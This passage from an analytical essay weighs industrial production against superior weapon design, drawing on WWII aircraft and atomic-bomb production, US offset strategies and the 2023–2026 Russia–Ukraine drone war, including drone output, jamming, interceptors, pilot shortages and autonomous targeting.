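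Those years gave American industry time to grow. US factories built 921 warplanes in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944, according to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*. Brian Potter's *How to Build 300,000 Airplanes in Five Years* (2024) reports that output of all types, measured by weight to account for the shift to bigger aircraft, rose 64-fold in five years, doubling every ten months on average. Before the war, workers had assembled aircraft largely by hand, and Potter estimates that a plane cost 30 to 40 times as much per pound as a car. The number of people building airframes rose from 59,000 in 1940 to 939,000 in 1943, and the floor space of engine factories grew from 1.7 million to 75 million square feet. Critics had ridiculed President Roosevelt's call for 50,000 planes a year as fantasy, but by 1944 the country was building almost twice that number, according to Air & Space Forces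 Magazine.

Car companies were important to this growth, but they could not simply make bombers in their car plants. Ford built a new factory at Willow Run in Michigan to produce the B-24, a four-engined bomber that another company had designed. Construction began in the spring of 1941, and the plant finished its first bombers in the second half of 1942. MiGFlug's *When America Built a Bomber Every Hour* (2026) dates the rate of one bomber every 63 minutes to the spring of 1944, three years after construction began. Vintage Wings' *Manufacturing Victory* puts peak output at 650 bombers a month and the workforce at 42,000. Ford had experience with assembly lines and with managing thousands of suppliers and workers, but it still needed new tools as well as the new factory. The Aerospace Industries Association gives firms with little or no aviation experience a substantial share of the credit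 for the wartime total.

Willow Run reached full output almost too late. By the spring of 1944, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, the United States was building more aircraft than it could use and had begun to cut back. The B-24 had first flown more than four years earlier. A country that needs three years to reach full output has to choose early what to build, and its enemy has those three years to develop something better.

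Germany expanded production quickly too. *Machine Tools and Mass Production*, a 2013 article in the *Economic History Review*, finds that German and American metalworking output followed very similar paths between 1929 and 1944, although German labour productivity grew more slowly during the war. The article therefore suggests that the United States owed much of its lead to the size of its industry before the war, a lead Germany could not close by growing at the same rate.

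Germany's V-2 missile and Type XXI submarine were remarkable weapons, but neither changed the outcome of the war. The V-2 was the first long-range ballistic missile, and the Allies could not shoot it down. Germany launched about 3,000, but each carried only about a tonne of explosive and could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. A British Lancaster bomber could carry several times as much and fly again the next night. The Type XXI could travel underwater faster and for far longer than earlier submarines. Germany commissioned more than 100, but because of faulty construction and the time needed to train crews, only two left on combat patrols before the surrender.

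The Allies also had better designs in some fields. The proximity fuze, a small radio device that detonates a shell near its target, was five times as effective as older fuzes, according to Wikipedia's *Military production during World War II*. It made existing guns more effective without requiring new ones, and American factories made millions of fuzes. Like better planning software, the fuze helped the larger force most.

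### The atomic bomb

The atomic bomb was the greatest advantage in weapons design of the Second World War. American surveyors later estimated that it would have taken about 220 B-29 bombers with ordinary bombs to match the damage one B-29 did at Hiroshima. But the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, spent most of its money on factories.

The United States had spent $1.89 billion on the atomic bomb project by the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee took 63% and the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State another 21%. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bombs, took 4%, as did a separate budget for research and development. The workforce peaked at about 125,000 in mid-1944, most of them building or running the plants. Los Alamos employed a couple of thousand people at most.

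These shares understate the importance of design, because the plants themselves had to be invented. No one had separated uranium isotopes on an industrial scale, and the project tried three methods at once, as well as making plutonium, because nobody knew which would work. One of the uranium plants, Y-12, cost $478 million, a quarter of the budget, and had largely shut down by the end of 1946 because a rival process worked better. A superintelligence that could have picked the best process in advance might have saved much of that money, but it would still have needed at least one enormous plant to produce the material.

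Despite this spending, the United States had produced only four bombs by August 1945. It tested one in New Mexico, dropped two on Japan and left one unused. Brookings puts the average cost at $5 billion per bomb in 1996 dollars, although later bombs were much cheaper because the plants already existed. The whole project cost less than a third of what the country spent on tanks. Delivery also depended on mass production, since the 46 B-29s that the Army Air Forces modified for the project were among nearly 4,000 built in American factories.

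The American monopoly on atomic bombs lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Spies inside the Manhattan Project had supplied the design, but the Soviet government still had to build its own reactors and plants. The American stockpile grew slowly, from 9 bombs in mid-1946 to 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. During those years the Soviet Union kept its armies in Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The monopoly therefore fell far short of a decisive strategic advantage, partly because the United States had so few bombs and partly because its leaders were unwilling to start another war.

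The atomic bomb supports both the case for design and the case for production. A new idea made a single aircraft as destructive as a fleet, and the country that had it first could strike without fear of nuclear retaliation. But physicists in several countries understood the idea, and only the United States could spare the factories and workers to build a bomb during the war. The Manhattan Project can't settle the remaining disagreement, which is whether superintelligence would find weapons that don't need huge industrial plants like those at Oak Ridge.

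### Offsetting Soviet numbers

After the war the United States made it official policy to counter the Soviet Union's larger forces with better technology, an approach called an *offset strategy*. In the 1950s President Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet army that NATO did not want to match soldier for soldier. The nuclear threat became less convincing as the Soviet Union built up its own arsenal, and from the 1970s the Pentagon turned to precision weapons, stealth and better sensors. The Hoover Institution's *The Arsenal of Democracy* credits the Carter and Reagan administrations with the investments in satellites and computing that made this shift possible.

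American forces tested these weapons in war against Iraq, never against the Soviet army, which is one reason the dispute between Biddle and the technologists matters so much. A third offset, announced in 2014 with China in mind, focused on autonomous machines and AI. *Offset-X Evolved* (Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues, 2025) calls for another, but warns that many new technologies no longer give a lasting advantage and need constant updating. It also urges the Pentagon to adopt a "production mindset", with spare capacity that can expand quickly, so the offset it proposes would depend on manufacturing almost as much as on research.

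### When quality won

Better weapons decided battles when their owner had enough of them before the enemy could respond. In 1991, the coalition had thousands of modern vehicles in the desert before the ground war against Iraq began, whereas Germany's Me 262 jet fighter and Type XXI submarine arrived when it had only months left. Better weapons also did best against an enemy who had no counter ready, either because none existed, as with the atomic bomb, or because the enemy failed to use well-known ones, as the Iraqis did at 73 Easting.

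How quickly the loser could rebuild also mattered. At Midway in June 1942, a smaller American fleet sank four Japanese aircraft carriers and lost one, thanks to good intelligence, persistent scouting and a good deal of luck. Carriers take years to build, and by 1943 American shipyards had far outpaced Japan's, so Japan never made up the loss. An army that lost the same share of its cheap drones might replace them in weeks. A short-lived advantage in quality is therefore worth more against ships, air bases or satellites than against anything a factory can make by the thousand.

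A new design can hurt a country that leads in numbers. Britain's launch of HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906 made every older battleship obsolete, including those in its own fleet, the largest in the world. The secretary of Britain's defence committee had urged the prime minister to cancel the ship and rely on the country's shipyards instead. The Hoover Institution describes how Germany responded with its own dreadnoughts, and Britain had to outbuild it again.

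## What does the drone war between Russia and Ukraine show?

Since 2023, Russia and Ukraine have each used millions of cheap drones and kept changing their designs to counter the other's. No other current war provides as much evidence about the roles of production capacity and design superiority when both sides are strong in both areas. Most of the figures come from the two governments or their soldiers, who have reasons to exaggerate.

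### How many drones each side builds

In late 2023 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced a plan to build about a million drones. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that by July 2026 he put output at ten million a year and wanted to double it with foreign support. РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* gives an estimate of 8–9 million FPV drones, which excludes bombers, fixed-wing drones and interceptors. The estimate comes from Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament.

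*Запад напуганом объемом выпуска российских FPV-дронов по 15 000 аппаратов в день*, published by the partisan Russian outlet vg-news.ru, quotes Russian First Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov as saying that Russian plants can now build in a day what took them a month in 2023. Ukrainian intelligence has given a figure for Russia's plans.

| Figure | What it measures | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
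| Ukraine: about 1 million drones | Plan, late 2023 | President Zelensky |
| Ukraine: 10 million drones a year | Output of all types, July 2026 | President Zelensky |
| Ukraine: 8 to 9 million FPV drones | Estimate for 2026 | Yehor Firsov |
| Russia: over 15,000 FPV drones a day, or about 5.5 million a year | Capacity, June 2026 | Denis Manturov |
| Russia: 7.3 million FPV drones | Plan for 2026 | Ukrainian intelligence |

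Manturov's capacity figure is a quarter below the plan, so either Russia meant to add plants during the year or one of the two numbers is wrong. The plan also includes 7.8 million warheads for various types of drones.

The Ukrainian numbers are not fully consistent either. *Ukrainian Military Calls on NATO Allies to Help* (Korshak, 2026) reports that a senior defence official warned in June that four million drones a year was nowhere near enough, and that Ukraine could build 20 million if its allies paid. Six weeks later Zelensky spoke of 10 million. Possibly 10 million was the number Ukraine could afford and 20 million the number its factories could make.

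*Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that the ministry's procurement agency ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many. The 370% in the headline is too high, because 3.7 times as many is a rise of 270%. Deliveries to one agency also don't measure national production, since charities such as the Prytula Foundation fund drones too.

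If Firsov and Ukrainian intelligence are both roughly right, Ukraine is building between 10% and 23% more FPV drones than Russia. Each side's output comes to at least 20 FPV drones a day for every kilometre of the roughly 1,000-kilometre front.

In June 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, cited Ukraine as a warning, arguing that it kept pioneering new approaches while Russia copied them and scaled up in a way Ukraine could not match (CNAS 2024). Ukraine has since caught up, partly with other countries' money. Powers notes that the European Union paid out €1.2 billion on one day in October 2026 to help Ukraine buy drones and missiles.

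### What the numbers did at the front

Drones now cause most Russian casualties. The Foreign Affairs essay *America's Drone Delusion* (Bronk, 2025) put the share at up to 70% in some parts of the front. *Russian Blood and Treasure* (McCabe, 2026) reports that some estimates exceeded 90% by mid-2026.

Ukrainian figures suggest that drones cause roughly 92% of Russian casualties. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) gives 302,000 Russian casualties from drones between January and late October. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s advance in Ukraine slows as casualties per square kilometer rise 3.5-fold* reports that Ukraine's General Staff counted an average of 32,800 Russian casualties a month from all causes between February and June, which would come to 328,000 over ten months. However, both counts come from the Ukrainian military, and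 a soldier crippled by a mine and then killed by a drone probably counts as a drone casualty.

Russian infantry has changed its methods in response. Firsov recalls assault groups of 30 to 50 soldiers early in the war and now sees groups of two to four. Ukrainian commanders follow them on video from reconnaissance drones, and an FPV drone can catch almost anyone in the open. A Ukrainian drone operator told Radio Svoboda that small Russian groups walk 15 to 20 kilometres to reach their positions, and that around the city of Kostiantynivka only one soldier in 15 survives. The operator has an obvious interest in saying so, but Russian military bloggers also estimate that soldiers who reach certain parts of the front live another 20 to 35 minutes on average, according to CBS News' *Some Russian soldiers last just minutes on front lines against Ukraine's drones*.

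McCabe describes a "kill zone" about 20 to 40 kilometres wide where movement is difficult. Bronk writes that drones wear down troops and supplies within 10 to 19 kilometres of the front line, which is roughly the same width counting both sides of the line.

Russia's advance slowed sharply in 2026. DeepState, a Ukrainian project that maps the front, recorded Russian gains of 450 to 550 square kilometres a month at the 2025 peak, 160 in April 2026 and 27 in July. A comparable Russian project shows larger gains but also a steep decline. In February, Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, had named a target of more than 200 Russian casualties per square kilometre, a level at which he thought further advance would become impossible. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the figure for the Donetsk region was then 156. By July the advance had nearly stopped, much as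 Fedorov had expected, but Russia kept attacking. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 1, 2026* (2026) calculates 1,132 casualties per square kilometre seized that month, or 353 if ground that Russian soldiers had only infiltrated is included.

*Syrsky Says Russia's 2026 Offensive Failed Despite Nearly 2-to-1 Troop Advantage* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) cites the Ukrainian commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, as saying that Russia attacked with almost twice as many troops as Ukraine. McCabe estimates that Russia lost two to three soldiers for every one Ukraine lost through much of the war, and nearly eight in the first half of 2026. If half as many soldiers inflict eight times the losses, each is 16 times as lethal as an enemy soldier. Under Lanchester's square law, a force outnumbered two to one needs soldiers only four times as lethal to match its enemy. These figures do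 not show whether Ukraine achieved this by having more drones.

The figure of 16 reflects everything that helps a Ukrainian soldier, including mines, trenches, artillery and the fact that Russia was attacking. A lead of at most a quarter in FPV output can explain little of it. McCabe also lists poor Russian tactics and training, corruption, low morale, Ukraine's defence in depth, and the decision of the American company SpaceX in early 2026 to limit Russian access to its Starlink satellite network. Most of these causes concern how each army used its weapons, as Biddle would expect.

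Drones also made up for Ukraine's shortage of soldiers. Livingstone found frontline units at 50% to 60% of full strength and, in some sectors, at most 12 fighters holding 5 to 10 kilometres. Ukraine could hardly have held this line without drones to watch the gaps and attack anyone who entered them.

### Hits, jamming and fibre-optic cable

Armies publish videos of their successful strikes, so the videos cannot show how often piloted drones hit their targets. CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024) warns that outsiders cannot tell what share of attempts the videos represent.

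At a rate of 8.5 million a year, Ukraine built about 7 million FPV drones between January and late October 2026, or 23 for each Russian casualty it attributes to drones. This ratio gives a sense of scale but not a hit rate, because many drones attacked vehicles, guns and buildings, others were still in storage, and heavier bomber drones caused some of the casualties. But at the prices Davis gives, 23 FPV drones cost less than a fifth as much as one Javelin missile, so Ukraine can afford many misses.

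Jamming causes many of those misses. An ordinary FPV drone sends its picture to the pilot by radio and receives steering commands the same way. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, so the pilot loses the picture or the drone stops responding. CNAS judged electronic warfare the most effective defence against drones in early 2024. It also found that both armies chose to buy more cheap drones instead of protecting each one from jamming, because protection would have raised the price noticeably.

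Design still mattered. According to Bronk, many drones from Western start-ups were ineffective or failed outright in Ukraine because of jamming and harsh conditions. The start-ups had engineering talent and money but less experience of the front than the Ukrainians and Russians who were modifying their own drones between attacks.

Fibre-optic drones avoid radio jamming because the picture and commands travel through a hair-thin glass cable that the drone unwinds as it flies. The drone has to carry the spool and cannot fly further than the cable reaches, which Bronk puts at about 24 kilometres for the longest-range types in common use. Some newer drones instead steer themselves over the last stretch of the flight. Defenders have also turned to nets, shotguns and light cannon, which work whether or not a drone uses radio.

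The small warheads on FPV drones are harder to improve. CNAS describes the drones as very cheap anti-tank weapons with about six times the range of the most advanced anti-tank missiles. But more often than not, a hit at best disables a large vehicle, and artillery or aircraft have to destroy it.

The supply of trained pilots and crews also limits how many drones an army can use, a constraint called the *operator bottleneck*. CNAS stresses that an FPV pilot needs considerable skill and has to stay fairly near the fighting, where the enemy can find and attack the crew. The Financial Times' *The elite Russian unit hunting Ukraine’s drone warriors* (2025) describes Rubikon, a unit Russia has formed to do this systematically. Killing a good crew may save more soldiers than shooting down a dozen of its drones, because a factory can replace the drones by the next day.

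### How long does an improvement last?

The clearest record comes from the Geran-2, a propeller-driven attack drone that Russia builds to an Iranian design, the Shahed-136. It flies hundreds of kilometres and explodes on its target. Russia adopted it in late 2022, when it could not replace its cruise missiles quickly enough. Ukraine at first fired expensive air-defence missiles at these drones. *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine’s Air Defences*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research organisation, calls the rate at which Ukraine used those missiles unsustainable.

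Ukrainian engineers began adapting racing drones to chase the Gerans in about 2024. RUSI's *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap* dates the first recorded kill to May 2025, seven months after tests of an interceptor called the Sting. The Prytula Foundation says each interceptor it funds costs under $2,000. Tactical radars guide the crews towards their targets, and the interceptors can reach Gerans above 3,000 metres except in bad weather.

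Russia responded with decoys, armour, rear-facing cameras to spot pursuers, and steep dives at 400 kilometres an hour. Ukraine kept up for a while, and Fedorov said its interception rate doubled in the first four months of 2026 (Kirichenko, 2026, *Ukrainian civilians face new threat from Russia’s upgraded jet drones*).

Then jet-powered drones became common. In July 2026, the Ukrainian air force told reporters that these drones reach 500 to 600 kilometres an hour, and the newest type 750, while most Ukrainian interceptors reach about 300. Aris (2026) adds in *Russia's jet-powered drones outpace Ukraine's interceptors* that Ukrainian firms were developing interceptors for more than 450 kilometres an hour and that some had already reached 700. Four months later, the analyst Jack Watling still found in RUSI's *Ukraine Straddles Diverging Fronts* that Russia's jet drones cruised too high for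 Ukraine's cheap interceptors.

| Improvement | Answer | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Geran-2, late 2022 | Interceptor drones, first kill in May 2025 | About two and a half years |
| Interceptor drones, May 2025 | Jet drones in growing numbers, June 2026 | About 13 months, or 56 weeks |
| Jet drones in growing numbers, June 2026 | Faster interceptors, in development by July 2026 | More than five months, with no cheap answer in wide use by late November |

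These intervals are long because each response required a different aircraft. An army can change a radio frequency or software much faster, so an advantage that depends on either probably lasts only weeks. Simple hardware also spreads quickly. Ukraine pioneered FPV attacks, but Russia was already using them against the Ukrainian counteroffensive in summer 2023. CNAS attributes this speed largely to commercial parts that anyone could buy.

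Robert Tollast, who wrote RUSI's account of the contest, attributes the jet drones to a military-industrial strategy that Russia had pursued for years, rather than to quick adaptation. Analysts at Ukraine's Centre for Defence Reforms anticipated them in early 2025, before an interceptor drone had scored its first recorded kill, but most of the effort went into improving defences against propeller drones. Ukraine was very good at making small changes quickly, but that did not help much against drones that flew twice as fast. This is fairly good evidence that a deep engineering base can produce a design advantage that a fast copier needs many months to match.

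Price may matter as much as speed. A May 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American defence website, considers an opponent who builds thousands of jet drones at $20,000 to $50,000 each. A defender who fires a $500,000 missile at each one spends 10 to 25 times as much as the attacker. The article calls for a guided interceptor missile costing thousands or low tens of thousands of dollars, which did not yet exist.

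### Long-range strikes

An FPV drone costs little and may pursue a single soldier. Long-range drones are more expensive and mostly attack fixed targets such as power stations and refineries, which the enemy can surround with air defences.

Figures for Russian production again mix plans, orders and capacity. In January 2026 Syrskyi said that Russia planned to build 1,000 drones a day (Литвин, 2026, *РФ планує випускати 1000 безпілотників на добу*). In October *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026) reported a Ukrainian intelligence estimate that Russia had ordered more than 100,000 for the year, or about 275 a day, though the order may include decoys and other types. Ukraine puts Russia's capacity for Geran-type drones at just over 36,000 a year, or about 100 a day, according to a Politico report relayed by *Росія планує різко збільшити виробництво ударних дронів*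 (2026). Treating Syrskyi's figure as current Geran production would therefore overstate it about tenfold.

Russia's attacks have still grown. In 2023 and 2024 it typically launched dozens of drones a night. By March 2025 it was launching 1,000 Gerans a week, plus decoys, and by mid-2026 Ukraine regularly faced 500 or more drones in one night. Syrskyi reported 3,500 drones shot down in May 2026 and expected Russia to raise the jet-powered share to half (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Russia to Double Jet Drone Strikes to 50%*).

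Interception results vary from night to night. During one salvo of 800 drones in September 2025, interceptor drones brought down 150, and guns, helicopters and aircraft brought down others. In an attack that РБК-Україна reported on 27 November 2026, Russia sent more than 100 drones and nearly 30 struck. Neither night gives a reliable average, and decoys make the defence look more effective than it is, because shooting one down prevents no damage.

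Ukraine launches similar numbers of drones at Russia. The French analyst Clément Molin compared statements from both sides and counted an average of 237 Ukrainian drones a day in April 2026. By late August, Zelensky said the average was 300 and the goal was 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

A RUSI study summarised by Euromaidan Press (December 2025) found that less than 10% of Ukrainian long-range munitions had reached a target, and that fewer still had any effect. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports that when Ukraine sent 100 to 150 drones at a well-defended site, about 10 typically got there, and that each drone cost $20,000 to $80,000. Ukraine therefore spent between $200,000 and $1.2 million for each drone that got through, about 10 to 15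 times the price of a single drone.

The study also describes something close to Hughes's salvo equations. To hit a hardened target, Ukraine often had to send more than 100 drones along one route to exhaust the defences there, and a smaller wave might have achieved nothing. It then sent cruise missiles or larger drones, because damaging the target required better weapons with bigger warheads.

Even with these losses, the campaign has hurt Russia. By the end of August 2026, Russian petrol production had fallen to about 80,000 tonnes a day against domestic demand of 115,000, according to Reuters figures cited by Militarnyi. RUSI's *Ukraine Has Imposed a Kerosene Shortage on Russia* reports that more than a third of the country's international airports had fuel supply problems by October. Refineries are large, flammable and impossible to move, so a wave of drones can damage one even if only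 a few get through.

Ukraine suffers at least as badly from deep strikes, and Watling thinks Russia has the advantage in them because Ukraine has fewer interceptors and spare parts and its power network is more fragile than it was a year earlier. *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions* (Fratsyvir, 2026) reports that Russia intends to spend heavily on these weapons in 2027, citing Zelensky's account of Russian documents.

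### The sceptical reading

Sceptics point out that drones have not won the war for either side. The most prominent Russian and Ukrainian offensives of early 2026 advanced 50 to 90 metres a day, which McCabe compares with the Battle of the Somme in 1916. In the opening phase of the invasion, before either side had millions of drones, armies advanced 3,000 to more than 7,000 metres a day. Drones have made attacking harder for both sides, so Russia has trouble seizing more territory and Ukraine has trouble retaking its own.

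In early 2024 CNAS concluded that drones had brought evolutionary rather than revolutionary change to the war. It found that massed artillery still dominated the battlefield, that the most important job of drones was finding targets, and that neither side could gain a decisive edge because each quickly copied the other. Drones now cause most casualties, so artillery no longer dominates by that measure, but the conclusion about copying has held up fairly well.

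RUSI's August 2026 study *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* concludes that Russia cannot meet all its needs with small precision weapons and will combine them with traditional guns. It also finds that Russia has no coherent way to restore *manoeuvre*, the ability to move large forces quickly.

Bronk argues instead that heavy bombs did more than drones to drive Ukraine out of its fortified positions in 2024 and 2025. Russian aircraft released hundreds of glide bombs a week from more than 60 kilometres behind the front. Each weighed 500 to 3,000 kilograms and could destroy a deep shelter that an FPV drone would barely damage. Bronk was writing before Russia's advance collapsed. Russia kept using glide bombs in 2026 but gained far less ground, which suggests that bombs are not enough when infantry cannot cross the kill zone to occupy the positions the bombs have destroyed.

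Both sides still need infantry. Firsov notes that Russia can take territory only by infantry assault, which exposes its soldiers to drones. Ukraine's thin line could also fail against a much larger attack. The operator who spoke to Radio Svoboda expected a new Russian mobilisation to speed up the advance, because "You can't keep track of everyone." Bad weather also helps Russia by making Ukrainian drones less efficient.

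The sceptics have a stronger case about the Pacific. A war between the United States and China would take place mostly at sea and in the air, over thousands of kilometres. The longest-range fibre-optic FPV drones reach 24 kilometres. Bronk expects uncrewed aircraft with the necessary range and stealth to cost up to $30 million each, which is too expensive to lose in large numbers. Simpler one-way drones with enough range would still cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each. A 2024 article in War on the Rocks argues that the drones the US Air Force needs against China differ from the ones Ukraine uses.

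That objection is about small, short-range drones, so it does not show that production matters less in the Pacific. Bronk thinks Taiwan could use hundreds of thousands or even millions of small drones effectively against troops landing on its beaches. He thinks the United States already has suitable missiles and decoys but too few of them, and he recommends that it greatly expand its capacity to produce long-range missiles and buy more fighters, bombers and submarines. RAND's calculation about cheap combat aircraft concerns much larger machines than FPV drones, so the experience of Ukraine neither confirms nor refutes it.

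Mandle (2025), writing for the US Army War College, considers drones a tactical advance that has not greatly changed strategic outcomes, but says full autonomy might do so.

### When both sides have numbers and copy quickly

In 2023 either army would have gained enormously from a few million FPV drones that its enemy lacked, but both got them within about three years. The ratio between the two sides changed less than the total number of drones, which made it dangerous for anyone to move near the front. Greater production on both sides therefore favoured the defender more than it favoured whichever side built slightly more. To break through with greater numbers, an attacker probably needs a very large lead before the defender has enough drones to cover its own side of the front.

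Design leads were real but short, and the side that held one needed production to use it in time. Ukraine's interceptors were of little use as prototypes in 2024 but very useful as mass-produced weapons in early 2026, by which time Russia's jet drones were on their way. If an AI could have cut the time between the Sting's tests and its first kill from seven months to one, Ukraine would have had six more months to benefit, provided that its factories and crews could also have been ready sooner.

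Advantages lasted longer when they depended on something the enemy could not buy or copy from wreckage. Russia's advantage of this kind was its experience with jet engines and missiles. Ukraine's was better access to American satellite links, which let its pilots steer drones far behind the front, while Russia struggled to hit moving vehicles that far behind the front. Watling reports that Russia is beginning to close this gap with drones that relay signals to one another, and that American interference with the satellite terminals is reducing Ukraine's advantage.

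Both countries can quickly replace lost drones, but not lost soldiers or destroyed power stations. Watling puts Russian casualties at more than 35,000 a month, and McCabe estimates recruitment at about 27,000. At those rates, the Russian army shrinks by about 8,000 soldiers a month, no matter how many drones its factories produce.

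## What changes when drones no longer need a pilot?

An army can use only as many FPV drones as its crews can fly. The number it launches in a day is therefore the smaller of two figures, the drones that reach the front and the flights its crews can make:

launches per day = min(drones delivered, crews × flights per crew)

An army hits the operator bottleneck when its crews can fly fewer drones than it receives. For example, a hypothetical army that receives ten million drones a year, the output Ukraine claims, and uses each of them once would need to launch about 27,400 a day. If each crew can fly ten a day, the army needs about 2,740 crews on duty every day. With only 1,500 crews, it launches 15,000 drones a day and stores the other 12,400. A second factory would not increase the number it launches, but 1,240 more crews would allow it to launch them all.

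An army of several hundred thousand could probably find 2,740 crews. But ten flights a day is a lot to expect of crews that also have to move, hide, repair equipment and wait out bad weather. If crews average three flights a day, the army needs about 9,100 of them on duty. If each crew has four members and works every other day, that makes roughly 73,000 people. Ukraine could hardly spare that many. Livingstone reports that analysts put the army's overall shortfall at 300,000 personnel, and that the average frontline soldier is 43 to 45 years old.

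Replacing a crew also takes longer than replacing a drone. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French research institute Ifri, concludes that armies must start training people early because they cannot shorten the training. Bondar (2026) reports in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030, not all of them for combat. She regards Russia's private drone schools, which revise their courses much faster than state schools do, as a central source of its combat power.

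Reliable figures for crew losses are hard to find, but a hypothetical example shows why Russia's Rubikon unit hunts drone pilots. If training a crew takes two months and no spare crew is available, killing a crew that flies ten drones a day prevents about 600 flights. If the army with 2,740 crews loses a tenth of them every month, it has to train 274 replacements a month, with about 550 crews in training at any time.

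### Four levels of autonomy

Software can take over a pilot's work in stages, and each stage relieves the bottleneck in a different way.

| What the software does | What a person still does | Use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guides the drone over the last few hundred metres | Flies it there and picks the target | Large scale on both sides |
| Finds the way without satellite signals | Sets the route and usually picks the target | Common, including on long-range drones |
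| Flies several drones at once | Gives the group its task and often takes over at the end | Small groups, usually three to eight |
| Selects the target | Chooses the area and the type of target | Russian attacks and Ukrainian tests |

Radio links fail most often in the last few hundred metres before the target, because of jamming or because the ground blocks the signal. With guidance software, the pilot marks a target and hands over control. Simple versions follow a patch of contrast in the camera image and, as Kostiuk and colleagues note, need no training data. Better versions are trained to recognise vehicles, so they can keep tracking one when it drives into shadow or behind branches.

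Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, reports that Ukrainian FPV drones began using this guidance on a large scale in 2025. Fixed-wing drones that reach about 240 kilometres behind the contested zone followed in 2026 and began hitting Russian supply convoys relentlessly that spring. Ukraine builds only tens of thousands of these a year, but Axe thinks they may prove decisive. It is less clear how many of the millions of FPV drones carry such software. Chiu (2026), in *Germany Finances 50,000 US-Ukrainian FPV Drones for Ukraine*, describes one order of 50,000 drones with targeting software from the American firm Auterion. That is less than two days of Ukraine's claimed output of all drones.

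A drone can navigate without satellites by comparing what its camera sees with stored pictures of the terrain. American Tomahawk cruise missiles did this in the 1980s, according to the Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian research group. Now a computer cheap enough to lose can do it, and Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* describes Ukrainian drones that use the method both near the front and on flights deep into Russia.

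Letting one person direct several drones addresses the bottleneck most directly. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system in which an operator marks an area on a map and the software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS, and the operator takes manual control of each only in the final minutes. An infantry battalion that used the system to carry supplies doubled its deliveries within a month. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* reports that in another Ukrainian unit, one pilot runs a raid by five bomber drones.

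The manual part of the flight limits how many drones one pilot can handle. If a flight lasts 30 minutes and the pilot has to steer for the last five, one pilot can handle at most six drones, and only if they arrive one after another. That is close to the group sizes Ukraine reports. For one pilot to handle sixty, software would also have to steer the drones at the end of the flight.

In the strict sense, a swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with each other without a person directing each one. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) criticises the common use of the word for any large drone attack. Kostiuk and colleagues found no true swarms operating at scale. The Ukrainian company Swarmer has trained its software on more than 82,000 combat missions to imitate experienced pilots, but units typically fly three to eight drones with it. Frontline soldiers told the researchers that they remained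 cautious because communications are unreliable and conditions change quickly.

Some announced drone swarms have not materialized. The Russian company Kronshtadt said in 2021 that an uncrewed jet would control up to ten smaller drones and reassign their tasks in flight. Bondar found no evidence that anyone had fielded the system, and Ukrainian soldiers had not seen it. By August 2025, industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

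### Drones that choose their own targets

Drones with machine vision still needed an operator to identify the target in June 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Russia has probably gone further since. Bondar concludes that it has likely used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian specialists who took apart captured V2Us found a computer able to run recognition software but none of the parts an operator would need to control the drone. The V2Us appeared to stay in groups by recognising markings painted on each other.

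The best-documented attack by drones that apparently had no pilot killed three civilians at a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts think no one was steering. The drones, a cheap type called Molniya, had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and about six flew together without transmitting. Investigators also found small Nvidia computers holding terrain images, along with code that showed which kinds of object the drone was looking for. An operator had apparently sent the drone to the petrol station to find the propane tanks by itself. The published photographs show computers from other drones in the attack, not the one that killed the three people, but the lack of antennas is hard to explain unless the drones were flying without a pilot.

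Ukraine says Russia has tested such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukraine is testing its own in occupied Crimea. So the first of the two Euromaidan Press articles, which drew on more than a dozen interviews, is out of date in saying that fully autonomous weapons do not exist. Its interviewees were mostly saying that nobody had made such weapons reliable enough for wide use, and that is still true. One of them, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that both sides already had the capability and expected them to adopt it increasingly over the next 18 months.

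### A better hit rate works like a bigger factory

Suppose 100 piloted drones hit 20 targets. If guidance software raises the hit rate to 60%, the same 100 drones hit 60. Without the software, the army would need 300 drones to hit that many, so the software has the same effect as tripling production. For an army short of crews, the software is better than tripling production, because crews would have to make three times as many flights to use 300 drones.

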